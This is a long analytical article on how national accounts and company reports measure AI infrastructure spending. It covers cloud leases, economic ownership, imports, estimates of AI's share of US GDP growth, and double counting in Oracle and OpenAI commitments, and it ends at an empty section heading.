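The bank that adapts an open model uses rented computing to make something lasting. Most companies instead rent computing for everyday work, such as answering customers' questions, and statisticians record these payments as intermediate consumption.

Suppose the bank then needs $100 million of servers, which last five years, to run its model. If it buys them, the national accounts record $100 million of equipment investment by the finance industry. If it rents the same servers through the cloud at the running example's rates, it pays $23 million a year, all of it intermediate consumption, and the $100 million of investment is recorded under the cloud company. Renting lowers the bank's value added by $23 million a year and raises the cloud company's by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. A whole economy could move its computing to the cloud this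 way without changing total investment, though investment would shift from banks, shops and factories to cloud companies.

### Who invests in a leased server

In ONS statistics, the user of equipment under a financial lease (the statisticians' term for a finance lease) counts as the investor because it is the economic owner, even though the lessor keeps legal title. Under an operational lease, the lessor counts as the investor.

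If the developer in the running example leases the servers for their full five-year life, the national accounts record $10 billion of investment by the developer, as if the cloud company had lent it the money to buy them. If the lease lasts only two years, they record the investment as the cloud company's.

Company accounts can differ from the national accounts because IFRS 16 puts both leases on the user's balance sheet. A British developer would report a $4.2 billion asset for its two-year lease, but the ONS would attribute the servers to the cloud company. If the developer included that asset in its reply to a capital spending survey, the national figures could count the same servers twice.

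The 2025 SNA extends the ownership rule to the cloud. According to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware should now count as a financial lease if the user bears the operating risk. US company accounts use a different test, so statisticians might well decide that some of CoreWeave's six-year customers are economic owners of the hardware, although CoreWeave treats their contracts as services.

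In the running example, that decision would move $10 billion of investment from the cloud company to the developer. The developer's payments of $2.3 billion a year would be recorded as loan repayments with interest instead of intermediate consumption. But the rule will be hard to apply, because a company that treats a contract as a service in its own books is unlikely to report it as investment in a survey.

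### The one-year rule for software

The ONS counts software that a data-centre operator holds under licence for more than a year as investment, and software held for a year or less as intermediate consumption. The 2025 SNA clarifies that a licence of more than a year counts as investment even if the software runs in the cloud. Company accounts are stricter, because the customer must be able to take the software away and run it elsewhere.

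If a company pays $3 million for three years' use of an AI system on the developer's servers, its accountants will probably expense the payment over three years, while statisticians should record $3 million of investment at the start. If the company instead buys three 12-month licences at $1 million each, statisticians should record intermediate consumption every year, although the software and the total price are the same.

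Descriptions of the 2025 rule differ on whether it covers annual subscriptions. Bontadini and colleagues describe it as covering licences of one year or more, while ONS puts the threshold at more than a year. Pay-per-use access to a model has no licence period, so spending on it remains intermediate consumption unless the customer is using the model to make an asset.

### One British data centre, several industries

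Because ONS assigns investment to the main business of the unit that reports it, the industry figures for the running example's cluster, if it stood in Britain, would depend on who owned which part:

| Owners | Real estate | Finance | Information and communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company owns everything | $0 | $0 | $14bn |
| Property company owns the building, cloud company owns the servers | $4bn | $0 | $10bn |
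| Property company owns the building, investment fund owns the servers and lets them on an operational lease | $4bn | $10bn | $0 |

An analyst who looked only at the information industry would find investment of $14 billion, $10 billion or zero for the same machines.

ONS can't work out total investment in data centres because none of its sources identifies them separately. Its figures for investment in computer hardware cover every business in the country and include laptops. Its construction figures count data centres as private industrial building, along with factories and warehouses. Trade data show that British imports of computers and communications equipment rose by £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, but not how much of that went into data centres. A new industry classification, which ONS will not use in its annual accounts before 2031, won't help because it will still sort reporting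 units by their main business.

A company that builds a data centre for its own use is even harder to find. It sells no data-centre services, so the site's contribution appears only as lower costs, and therefore higher value added, in the company's own industry.

An experimental ONS measure comes closer to a total. It put British investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*. But it excludes cooling systems, power distribution equipment, server racks and data centres owned by property companies.

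Physical measures may be a better guide to growth. ONS cites energy ministry figures showing that the number of data centres serving outside customers rose 8% between 2020 and 2024, from 221 to 239, while data centres' electricity use rose 41%. Counting sites alone would therefore suggest much slower growth.

### The capital that other industries rent

Assigning the investment to cloud companies makes it harder for economists to measure how far AI has spread. One sign of its spread would be a rising share of income going to AI capital (software, data and computing) in industries that use AI but don't produce it. Those industries rent much of their AI capital, so the official figures leave part of it out. Bontadini and colleagues call this the cloud asset boundary problem in a preliminary draft.

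They divide the economy into a sector that produces AI and software and a sector that uses them, then separate the using companies' cloud spending by purpose. If a company rents computing to build something lasting, such as a fine-tuned model, statisticians should add the rent to the cost of that asset. If it uses the computing in day-to-day production, the paper treats the payment as rent on "shadow capital", which the company uses but somebody else owns:

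M = r × K

M is what the using companies pay for AI cloud services in a year, K is the stock of capital they are in effect using, and r is the yearly rent per dollar of it. The bank pays $23 million for the use of $100 million of servers, so r is 23%. The paper then compares AI capital's income with wages in the using sector:

(recorded income from AI capital + M) ÷ wages

For the producing sector it subtracts M, because the cloud companies' recorded income already includes that rent.

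If the bank pays $200 million in wages, the ratio is 11.5% when it owns the servers and zero when it rents them. Adding back the $23 million cost of the servers restores the 11.5%. But a real cloud bill also covers the building, power and operating staff, which at the running example's rates would add $12 million and bring the bill to $35 million. The formula adds back the whole bill, so it would give 17.5%, which is about 50% too high.

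The paper applies the correction to US businesses outside farming from 1987 to 2024. Without it, the share of income going to digital capital rises sharply from 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. Adding cloud payments back appreciably raises other industries' payments for digital capital and narrows the gap between them and the software producers. The paper shows this in a chart and gives no percentages. It takes the cloud payments from Mordor Intelligence, a market-research firm, and removes the software producers' share using BEA tables of what each industry buys from the others.

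Bontadini and colleagues call their adjustment a lower bound because it leaves out unrecorded investment in AI models. But it could easily be too high as an estimate of AI capital, since their data don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services such as storage.

The correction moves income from one sector to another and leaves the total roughly unchanged. An analyst who added M to the using industries without subtracting it from the cloud companies would count the same income twice. According to the paper, the recorded total could still be distorted if cloud companies earn unusually high profits, because the move to the cloud may then raise capital's overall share of income even though companies are using no more capital.

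The paper's claim about productivity is less convincing. Subtracting the cloud bill lowers a company's value added, which makes it look less productive, while leaving out the rented capital makes it look more productive. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first effect to be larger while AI spending is growing fast. But if a retailer spends $5 million more on AI services and sells $5 million more as a result, its value added, staff and capital are all unchanged under the present rules, so its productivity is flat. Under the corrected rules, its value added and the value of the capital services it uses both rise by $5 million, so its productivity is still flat. If the services had raised sales by only $3 million, the shortfall would be $2 million under either method. A large bias would require another error, such as a bad price index.

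No official price index exists for AI models, so the paper builds a trial one from the list prices of 19 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word, and the price per token fell by about 24.5% a year. Dividing each price by the model's capability score from Epoch AI, to adjust for the models' growing abilities, gives a fall of 38.5% a year, with a plausible range of 14% to 56%. This adjustment is somewhat arbitrary because the scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% better than one that scores 130 in any clear sense. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a new price index that draws partly on hosting prices, but it covers only software that consumers buy.

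The correction also leaves out AI developers, who are some of the heaviest renters of AI chips. Bontadini and colleagues accept that a developer's computing bill is a true input to the AI it sells, so the $1.4 billion that the developer in the running example spends on serving customers stays intermediate consumption. Their correction addresses the spread of AI to banks and shops, and it would do little to show how much computing each developer uses.

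The rent that could move to the using industries is also well below the investment already in the accounts so far. The paper estimates that AI applications, models, software tools and cloud infrastructure earned about $72 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with $180 billion for AI chips, which the buyers record as investment. Consumers and AI developers paid part of the $72 billion, and that part would not move to the using industries.

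### Servers that stand abroad

If the servers and the user are in the same country, cloud accounting only moves investment between industries. But if the bank is British and the servers are in Ireland, the $100 million counts as Irish investment, and Britain's investment figures leave out computing that the bank depends on every day.

Coyle and Poquiz list cross-border inputs among the main gaps in measuring AI, and this gap is unlikely to close soon. Cloud companies pool their machines and move work between sites, so neither the customer nor the statistician can usually tell where a job ran. Guidance prepared in October 2025 for the new international standards, which Bontadini and colleagues cite, describes tracing the location as impractical for most agencies and recommends following the payments instead. If the bank pays the cloud company's British subsidiary, the service may look domestic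 at first, although the servers are in Ireland.

### Servers that cloud companies build

When a cloud company assembles its own servers, the investment can be missing entirely from the national total. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017), in *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment*, asked why official US investment in IT equipment had been so weak since 2007 when IT service companies were reporting huge increases in capex. They suspected that companies were buying components and building the equipment themselves. Statisticians can easily mistake purchases of processors and circuit boards for intermediate consumption, and nobody sells the finished server, so there is no sale to count as investment.

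Their rough correction used BEA's records of what IT service industries buy from other industries. The Federal Reserve (2017) published the yearly figures:

| Year | Official IT equipment investment | With self-built equipment added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $161bn | $172bn | 7% |
| 2007 | $187bn | $215bn | 15% |
| 2015 | $174bn | $233bn | 34% |

Official investment fell by about 7% between 2007 and 2015, while the corrected figure rose by 8.5%, so the omission changed the direction of the trend as well as the level of measured investment.

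*The Rise of Cloud Computing*, a later book chapter by the same three economists, considers another explanation. Cloud companies keep their servers busier than individual businesses do, so the economy needs fewer servers for the same amount of computing. This could account for much of the weakness, since companies that move to the cloud stop buying their own machines. But it doesn't explain what happened to the components that the IT service industries bought, so the economists still think self-built equipment belongs in the investment figures.

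It is unclear whether BEA has since closed this gap, but either way the 34% probably doesn't apply to AI servers. BEA estimates equipment investment mainly from the supply of finished goods, which is domestic production plus imports minus exports. If a manufacturer in Taiwan or Mexico ships a finished rack to an American data centre, the trade data should record it as a computer and BEA should count it, whoever designed it. BEA is more likely to miss chips that arrive as parts for assembly in the US, which fits with Carpinelli and colleagues' suspicion that agencies record some AI servers as intermediate inputs.

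This error could be large. If the cloud company in the running example imported $10 billion of parts and BEA missed the assembly, measured investment would be $4 billion instead of $14 billion. GDP would also be about $10 billion too low, because BEA would subtract the imports without counting the investment they went into.

### Planned accounts and survey questions

Adopting AI, unlike adopting earlier information technology, does not always require large capital investments, according to a working paper by Highfill and Samuels summarised in BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*. This is what one would expect if adopters rent computing power, and a survey of equipment purchases would therefore miss most of them.

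In late November 2026, BEA still listed its experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy as planned for 2026. Readers may need to search for them under a different name, since an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The agency's nearest existing product is a satellite account for the digital economy, similar to the thematic account ONS is planning for AI. The latest estimates on BEA's *Digital Economy* page end in 2022.

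Britain's plan is at a similar stage. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised in September 2026, sets out the products that the account should cover but lists residency and economic ownership among the unsolved problems. These determine who is recorded as investing in a rented server and in which country. A thematic account could group the $4 billion building and the $10 billion of servers under one heading, but only if ONS can first identify them in its surveys.

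Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a separate category for AI equipment within investment, and another for AI services within the figures on what each industry buys. It also recommends that BEA and its foreign counterparts build tables that trace AI investment and services across borders. In the meantime, it suggests an index of AI use based on the token counts that developers already keep for billing. The index would measure how heavily each industry uses AI without a new survey, but its compilers would have to convert tokens from very different models into a common unit.

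*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates an "AI GDP". Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025, because the paper counts better chips and better algorithms as extra output along with new data centres. Spending on AI grew far more slowly, so a satellite account in current dollars would show much less growth than a quality-adjusted one.

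In 2025 the US Census Bureau proposed dropping the details on finance leases and software from the capital spending part of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025). Without the finance-lease figures, statisticians would find it harder to tell which companies are the economic owners of equipment they don't legally own.

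The foundation, an American think tank, asked the bureau to keep a question on software and add one on AI spending, including subscriptions and cloud services. It also suggested trial questions on what companies pay for usage-based access to outside models. The companies' answers would supply much of the M in Bontadini and colleagues' formula, in place of a market-research estimate.

To save companies effort, the foundation would let them report one figure for all their software spending, whether they recorded it as an asset or an expense. The total would be more complete, but statisticians would still have to work out how much of it was investment.

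## How much of the AI build-out shows up in GDP growth

Economists have credited AI with anything from none to nearly all of US growth in 2025. In Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year*, Jason Furman attributes 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, says AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year. Both used official data, but Furman counted all the spending, while Hatzius allowed for the imports that much of it paid for. Furman later estimated, also allowing for imports, that the data-centre build-out has raised GDP by about 0.3%.

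### What an imported server does to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When the cloud company in the running example imports $10 billion of servers, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, so GDP doesn't change. The $4 billion building adds $4 billion to GDP if American builders use American materials. The cluster therefore raises investment by $14 billion but GDP by only $4 billion. The developer gets the same computing power as it would if the servers were made in the United States.

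The other $10 billion adds to production in the countries that make the servers and their parts. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that Taiwan's exports of AI-related goods to the United States reached roughly 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

GDP subtracts imports only to remove foreign goods that investment already includes. If the cloud company had bought no servers, both entries would disappear and GDP would be the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant misread this subtraction in November 2026. It reported an estimate by analysts at the company Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back.

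The two entries can also appear in different categories. If an importer brings in the servers in September and stores them until January, the matching addition in the third quarter is in inventories rather than equipment investment. An analyst who compares only equipment investment with imports would then wrongly see a $10 billion loss. This may have affected the third quarter of 2026. Kommersant links the surge in imports to tariffs due on 4 December, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies inventories as the biggest difference from the quarter before.

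Spending's contribution to GDP growth depends on how much it rises from the previous year. If the cloud company adds an identical cluster every January, construction adds $4 billion to GDP each year but raises growth only in the first year, even though the company's computing power keeps growing.

### How the estimates were made

Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff who warned about capex figures, estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Each category contributes roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its annualised growth, so a category that is 1% of GDP and grows by 8% in a quarter contributes about 0.32 percentage points (1% × 4 × 8%). Axios reports that for the first quarter of 2026 this method gave 0.73 points,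 or 35%, of the 2.1% growth that BEA had published at the time. Before the subtraction of 0.45 points for imports, the contribution was 1.18 points, or 56%.

Soto and colleagues subtract only part of computer imports, because some go to households. They scale them by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, they would subtract only $6 billion for the example's servers, and the purchase would seem to add $4 billion to GDP. This average share is probably too low for computers when data centres are buying so many, so 0.73 may be somewhat high. Computer hardware also makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh that Axios cites. Some of the rest, such as cooling and electrical equipment, goes into the data centres and power facilities that Soto and colleagues count,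 which may also make their estimate too high. Their total leaves out communications equipment, including networks inside data centres, which lowers the estimate.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis post *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) attributes 39% of growth to investment in hardware, software, research and development, and data centres, apparently without subtracting imports. Gizmodo applies this figure to the third quarter of 2025, but the post's abstract refers to the first nine months, which makes more sense. Growth averaged about 2.5% over those three quarters in the data available at the time, so 39% is about one percentage point. In the third quarter alone, growth was 4.3%, so 39% would be 1.7 points. Judging by Carpinelli and colleagues, information processing equipment and software can't have contributed much more than 0.2 points in that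 quarter, and research and buildings could hardly have supplied the other 1.5.

Carpinelli and colleagues, at the Bank of Italy, subtracted imports of technology products from investment in information processing equipment and software. This reduced its contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. They found a contribution of 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, with an average of around 20% of growth.

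In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, the ING economist Knightley compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out quarterly swings. All information processing equipment, software and data centres account for 50% of growth. Leaving out items such as medical instruments and photocopiers reduces this to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors reduces it to 36%. Subtracting imports changes the share more than the choice of categories does here, but neither explains a gap as wide as the one between 92% and zero.

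In September 2025, Goldman's economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to true GDP since 2022, but only $45 billion to officially measured GDP (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). To get the larger figure, they started from the revenues of AI infrastructure companies and removed price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad and imported inputs. They argued that official statistics treat many chips as inputs, which count only when somebody buys the finished product. Goldman's later estimate of "basically zero" covers only 2025.

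Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the estimate of zero. It estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to measured growth in 2025, and would have contributed 0.6 if BEA had not undermeasured IT equipment. It argues that the estimate of zero omits buildings, non-IT equipment, and AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. The running example supports this argument. In its first year, the imported servers add nothing to GDP, but the building adds $4 billion and the developer's research computing adds $2.1 billion. An estimate that covers only servers and their imports would miss this $6.1 billion.

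| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | None | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | Hardware, software, research, data centres | Apparently none | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Technology products | About 20% of growth |
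| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | AI equipment | "Basically zero" |
| Morningstar | 2025 | IT and other equipment, buildings, AI services treated as investment | Yes | 0.4 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power facilities, computers | Part of computers and parts | 0.73 points, or 35% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Computers and semiconductors | 36% of growth |

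AI's share of GDP growth also depends on growth in the rest of the economy, which BEA keeps revising. When Furman made his calculation, BEA's growth figures for the first two quarters of 2025 were −0.6% and 3.8%. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows 0.1% and 4.0%. If AI's contribution had stayed at about 1.5 points, the revision alone would have cut Furman's 92% to about 72%.

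GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 has been revised to only 0.2%. Before the revision, Soto and colleagues estimated that AI contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth that quarter before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. Those contributions would be 375% and 70% of the revised growth. When growth is close to zero, percentage points are much safer to compare than shares.

### Counting only the excess over an earlier trend

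All the shares of growth in the table attribute the whole increase in the chosen categories to AI. But companies bought computers and software before ChatGPT and would have bought more of them anyway. The excess-over-trend method extends the pre-2023 trend and counts only the spending above it as AI. Soto and colleagues describe this method but do not use it for their own estimate.

Suppose businesses spent $100 billion on computers in 2022 and had been adding $10 billion a year. The trend reaches $130 billion in 2025 and $140 billion in 2026. If actual spending is $220 billion and then $300 billion, the excess over the trend rises from $90 billion to $160 billion. Under this method, AI accounts for $70 billion of the $80 billion increase in spending in 2026, so subtracting the trend makes little difference.

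For software, it could matter a lot whether we attribute all spending growth to AI or only the growth above trend. Suppose spending rises from $700 billion to $770 billion in a year when the old trend would have added $55 billion. Counting all growth attributes $70 billion to AI, while counting only the excess attributes $15 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, according to BEA's first estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

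Companies spend about three times as much on software as on computers, so moderate growth in software spending adds a lot to GDP growth. Knightley accepts that his 36% estimate includes some ordinary technology spending but lowers it only to about a third. That reduction is reasonable for servers but probably too small for software.

As Soto and colleagues point out, this method becomes less reliable each year because changes other than AI also push spending away from the old trend. It also measures the extra spending in a whole category, not the spending on AI. If a company buys $30 billion of AI servers and cancels $10 billion of ordinary ones, the excess is $20 billion. That is the correct effect on total investment, but it understates spending on AI servers.

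Knightley finds that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, through the first quarter of 2026. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is taking construction workers and other resources away from other projects. If the builders of the example's data centre would otherwise have built a $4 billion hospital, GDP would have been the same without AI, but AI's measured contribution would still be $4 billion. So none of these shares shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

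### The third quarter of 2026

In the newest figures, private spending grew faster than domestic production. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Private consumption and fixed investment, which include imported goods, together grew 5.8%.

In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted. BEA had revised both upwards since its first estimate.

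Chinn's calculation doesn't prove that AI added nothing to growth in the quarter, because it leaves out data centres and power stations, the parts of the build-out that American workers produce. It also subtracts all semiconductor imports, though some chips go into cars and household goods. But it does show how badly a net figure can track the build-out. Knightley's net share was 36% for the year to the second quarter, and Chinn's was roughly zero for the third quarter, when equipment investment was growing very fast.

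### Domestic production and installed computing power

Commentators often use the same number to measure how much AI adds to American production and how much computing power companies are installing. Figures net of imports are the right place to start for measuring production, which concerns income and jobs in the United States. But a forecaster of computing power needs to count imported servers too, because the amount installed doesn't depend on where the servers were made.

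Investment captures only part of AI's contribution to domestic production, because data centres also produce output once they open. Carpinelli and colleagues used a second method, adding up growth in the value added of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. It gave 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. That share is too high for AI alone, because these industries do much more than AI. Computer systems design, which includes ordinary IT consulting, accounted for more than half of the second-quarter figure.

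Carpinelli and colleagues also expect sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as companies spent on building them. Their estimate uses list prices, at which a data centre pays for itself in about a year, and assumes that a large share of its services goes to final users. In the running example, the yearly rent is only a quarter of the cluster's cost, and $1.4 billion of the $3.5 billion is an input to the developer's products. With long contracts like that one, the effect on GDP would arrive much more slowly but continue after construction stopped.

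Rising share prices also add to GDP through consumer spending, though this effect is less certain. Knightley estimates that the rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT's release has increased consumer spending by about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP, assuming households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. He attributes the entire rise to AI, including gains that would have happened without it.

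Physical estimates measure computing power much better than anything in GDP. *Measuring the AI Economy* starts from projected electricity use in US data centres and works out how many hours each type of chip could run. By this estimate, American AI computing in 2025 was equivalent to the output of 10.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, up 214% from 3.4 million in 2024. Goldman put AI's contribution to GDP growth in 2025 at about zero. Spending on AI computing, valued at rental prices, grew more slowly, by 142%, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The estimate relies on electricity projections made in 2024, but a separate calculation from chip sales gives a broadly similar result.

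Where physical data aren't available, investment before subtracting imports is a better guide to computing power than the net contribution to growth, as long as it covers only computers and not all technology. Baker notes that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after years of decline, so growth in dollar spending now overstates growth in equipment.

Imports are a useful indicator because customs data count imported servers, which cancel out in GDP. De Soyres and colleagues track three customs codes covering servers, graphics cards and their parts, and find $272 billion of world trade in these goods in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. They avoid the code for graphics processors alone because it shows far fewer American imports than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably since most of the chips arrive inside servers. The three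 codes also include some ordinary computer parts, and part of the early-2025 surge came from companies buying ahead of tariffs, so a single quarter's imports can badly misstate how fast computing power is growing.

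## Adding up the figures without counting the same servers twice

Customs records, company accounts and GDP each measure the AI build-out at a different point, so adding their figures together can count the same servers more than once. In the running example, if the cloud company rents its building, the server makers' sales, the cloud company's capex and the developer's first-year bill add up to $23.5 billion for $10 billion of equipment.

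The sales and the capex are one payment that two companies record. The rent is a separate payment, but most of it pays the cloud company back for the servers. The error grows as the rent accumulates. After five years the developer has paid $17.5 billion in rent and the sum of the three figures is $37.5 billion, although nobody has bought another server. Including the chip designer's sales to the server makers would count the chips yet again.

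Statisticians avoid double counting in GDP by subtracting what each producer buys from the others. Company accounts rarely give enough detail for that, so an outsider has to decide which figures to leave out.

### Order backlogs

A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. US companies disclose it as "remaining performance obligations". Every contract in a seller's backlog is also somebody else's commitment, and both sides may publish the sum. Suppose again that the parties in the example sign in 2026 for a cluster that opens in 2029:

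| Contract | Buyer's commitment | Seller's backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of computing | Developer, $17.5bn | Cloud company, $17.5bn |
| Servers | Cloud company, $10bn | Server makers, $10bn |
| 15 years in the building | Cloud company, $5.25bn | Property company, $5.25bn |
| Total | $32.75bn | $32.75bn |

The two columns add up to $65.5 billion for a cluster that costs $14 billion to build. Dropping the sellers' column halves the total but still leaves some double counting, because the cloud company will pay for the servers and the building out of the developer's $17.5 billion. The overlap is only partial because $3.5 billion of the building's rent falls due after the developer's five-year contract ends.

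Guarantees can add another commitment to the same servers. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* describes Nvidia as backing CoreWeave with a promise to buy its spare capacity. If a chip maker promised to rent the example's cluster should the developer drop out, two companies would have commitments to the same machines, but at most one would be paying for any given hour.

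### OpenAI, Oracle and their suppliers

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of its Stargate data-centre programme, is the simplest real case. The owners, Blue Owl Capital and the data-centre developer Crusoe, raised $15 billion in debt and equity for its eight buildings, according to a *Financial Times* report that Siegler quotes. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, install about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI. The newspaper put the price of the chips at about $40 billion.

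The $15 billion for buildings and the $40 billion for chips cover different assets, so their sum, $55 billion, is a reasonable estimate of what the campus cost. Oracle's rent to the owners and OpenAI's rent to Oracle don't belong in that total because they pay for the same assets. The money pledged to Stargate doesn't belong either, because Stargate had not invested in the site at the time of the report.

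The figures for the wider programme are harder to separate. OpenAI (2025) announced a $500 billion commitment for 10 gigawatts, an investment of more than $400 billion over three years in the nearly 7 gigawatts planned so far, and a partnership with Oracle worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 gigawatts. Adding these figures to get $1.2 trillion would count some of the same investment more than once, because the $400 billion is part of the $500 billion and the Oracle sites are among the 7 gigawatts.

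The $300 billion also seems to be a different kind of sum. TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as the price of computing power, averaging $60 billion a year from 2027, which would make it rent. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors each gigawatt takes roughly $50 billion to $60 billion of total spending, so 4.5 gigawatts would cost $225 billion to $270 billion to build. Five years of OpenAI's payments would exceed that, much as the developer's $17.5 billion exceeds the $14 billion cost of the cluster in the example.

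In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion and capex of $55.7 billion for the financial year that ended in May. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) covers the leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres.

| Party | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than $300bn | About five years of computing from Oracle |
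| Oracle | $664bn | Backlog with all customers, August 2026 |
| Oracle | $288bn | Future rent on leases not yet begun, August 2026 |
| Oracle | $55.7bn | Capex, year to May 2026 |
| Crusoe and Blue Owl | $15bn | Money raised for the Abilene buildings |
| Nvidia | About $40bn | Oracle's planned chip purchases for Abilene |

The column adds up to about $1.36 trillion, but that total isn't meaningful because it counts some of the same money more than once. OpenAI's $300 billion is probably included in Oracle's $664 billion. Oracle will pay its landlords with money from its customers. Crusoe and Blue Owl will recover their $15 billion from the rent Oracle pays, and Oracle's capex already includes some of the $40 billion of chips.

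The overlaps can't be removed exactly. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and the public statements of Oracle and OpenAI and found no breakdown of the backlog by customer, so OpenAI's share is an outside estimate, though a well-founded one. The closest figure in a filing is for a contract Oracle disclosed in June 2025, worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. That is about half the reported average of $60 billion a year. The payments may start low and rise, or the filing may cover only part of what the two companies agreed in July.

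Simply subtracting Oracle's leases from its backlog would also be wrong. Oracle warns investors that its leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, and TechRadar reports that the leases it had signed by November 2025 run for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over 17 years, the $288 billion in leases comes to about $17 billion a year. A five-year customer contract would cover roughly $85 billion, and Oracle would need a renewal or other customers to cover the remaining $200 billion or so.

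Customers are also beginning to buy the chips themselves. In June, Oracle (2026) said that in most of its recent large AI contracts the customer had either paid in advance for the GPUs or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. The two arrangements together cover $75 billion of hardware. Oracle's capex includes the GPUs that customers prepay for but not the ones they supply, and Oracle doesn't publish the split between them.

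### A rule for adding up

The safest method is to count at only one point in the chain. For equipment, that can be either the server makers' sales or the buyers' purchases, each of which is $10 billion in the example's first year and zero in the next four. For use of the equipment, it can be the developer's bill, which is $3.5 billion each year. If the building matters, it needs a separate count of construction.

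Counting cloud companies' purchases misses the GPUs that Oracle's customers supply, while counting server makers' sales includes them. Cloud revenue includes conventional services such as web hosting and databases, which probably still account for most of it, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. It can also count the same machines twice, because cloud companies rent from one another. If a second cloud company rented the example's cluster for $3.5 billion and resold the time to the developer for $4 billion, the two companies would together report $7.5 billion of revenue from one set of machines.

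Yearly sums should also be kept separate from multi-year commitments. Oracle expects about 13% of its backlog, or roughly $86 billion, to become revenue within 12 months, as EconoTimes reports, and about half within 36 months, according to 龙玥's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), an account of Oracle's September earnings call. Only the $86 billion, not the full $664 billion backlog, can be compared with a year's capex. Adding Oracle's past capex to its backlog would also count some chips twice. At Abilene, for example, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings by September 2026, so it had already paid for many of the chips, while OpenAI's future rent for them was presumably still in the backlog.

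Backlogs are also a poor guide to growth, because customers sign contracts before the computers are in place. In the year to May 2026, Oracle's backlog rose by 363%, while its cloud infrastructure revenue rose by 77%. In the following quarter, the backlog was only 46% higher than a year earlier, while cloud infrastructure revenue was up by 121%. Some contracts also shrink before any computers arrive. According to Fortune, OpenAI's data-centre deal with Nvidia came in $145 billion below the sum first reported.

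Purchases and rental value also need to be kept separate, because a purchase pays for several years of computing, while rent pays for computing as the customer uses it. Customer prepayments make the two harder to separate. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex in the quarter to August 2026 and received $11.4 billion in advance from customers. Adding the two would count $11.4 billion twice. Oracle also publishes a net figure of $18.0 billion, which subtracts the prepayments and makes a small adjustment for short-term financing. The net figure is useful for judging how much money Oracle has to find, but the full $28.5 billion is better for estimating how many servers it bought.

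### Estimating computing from electricity use

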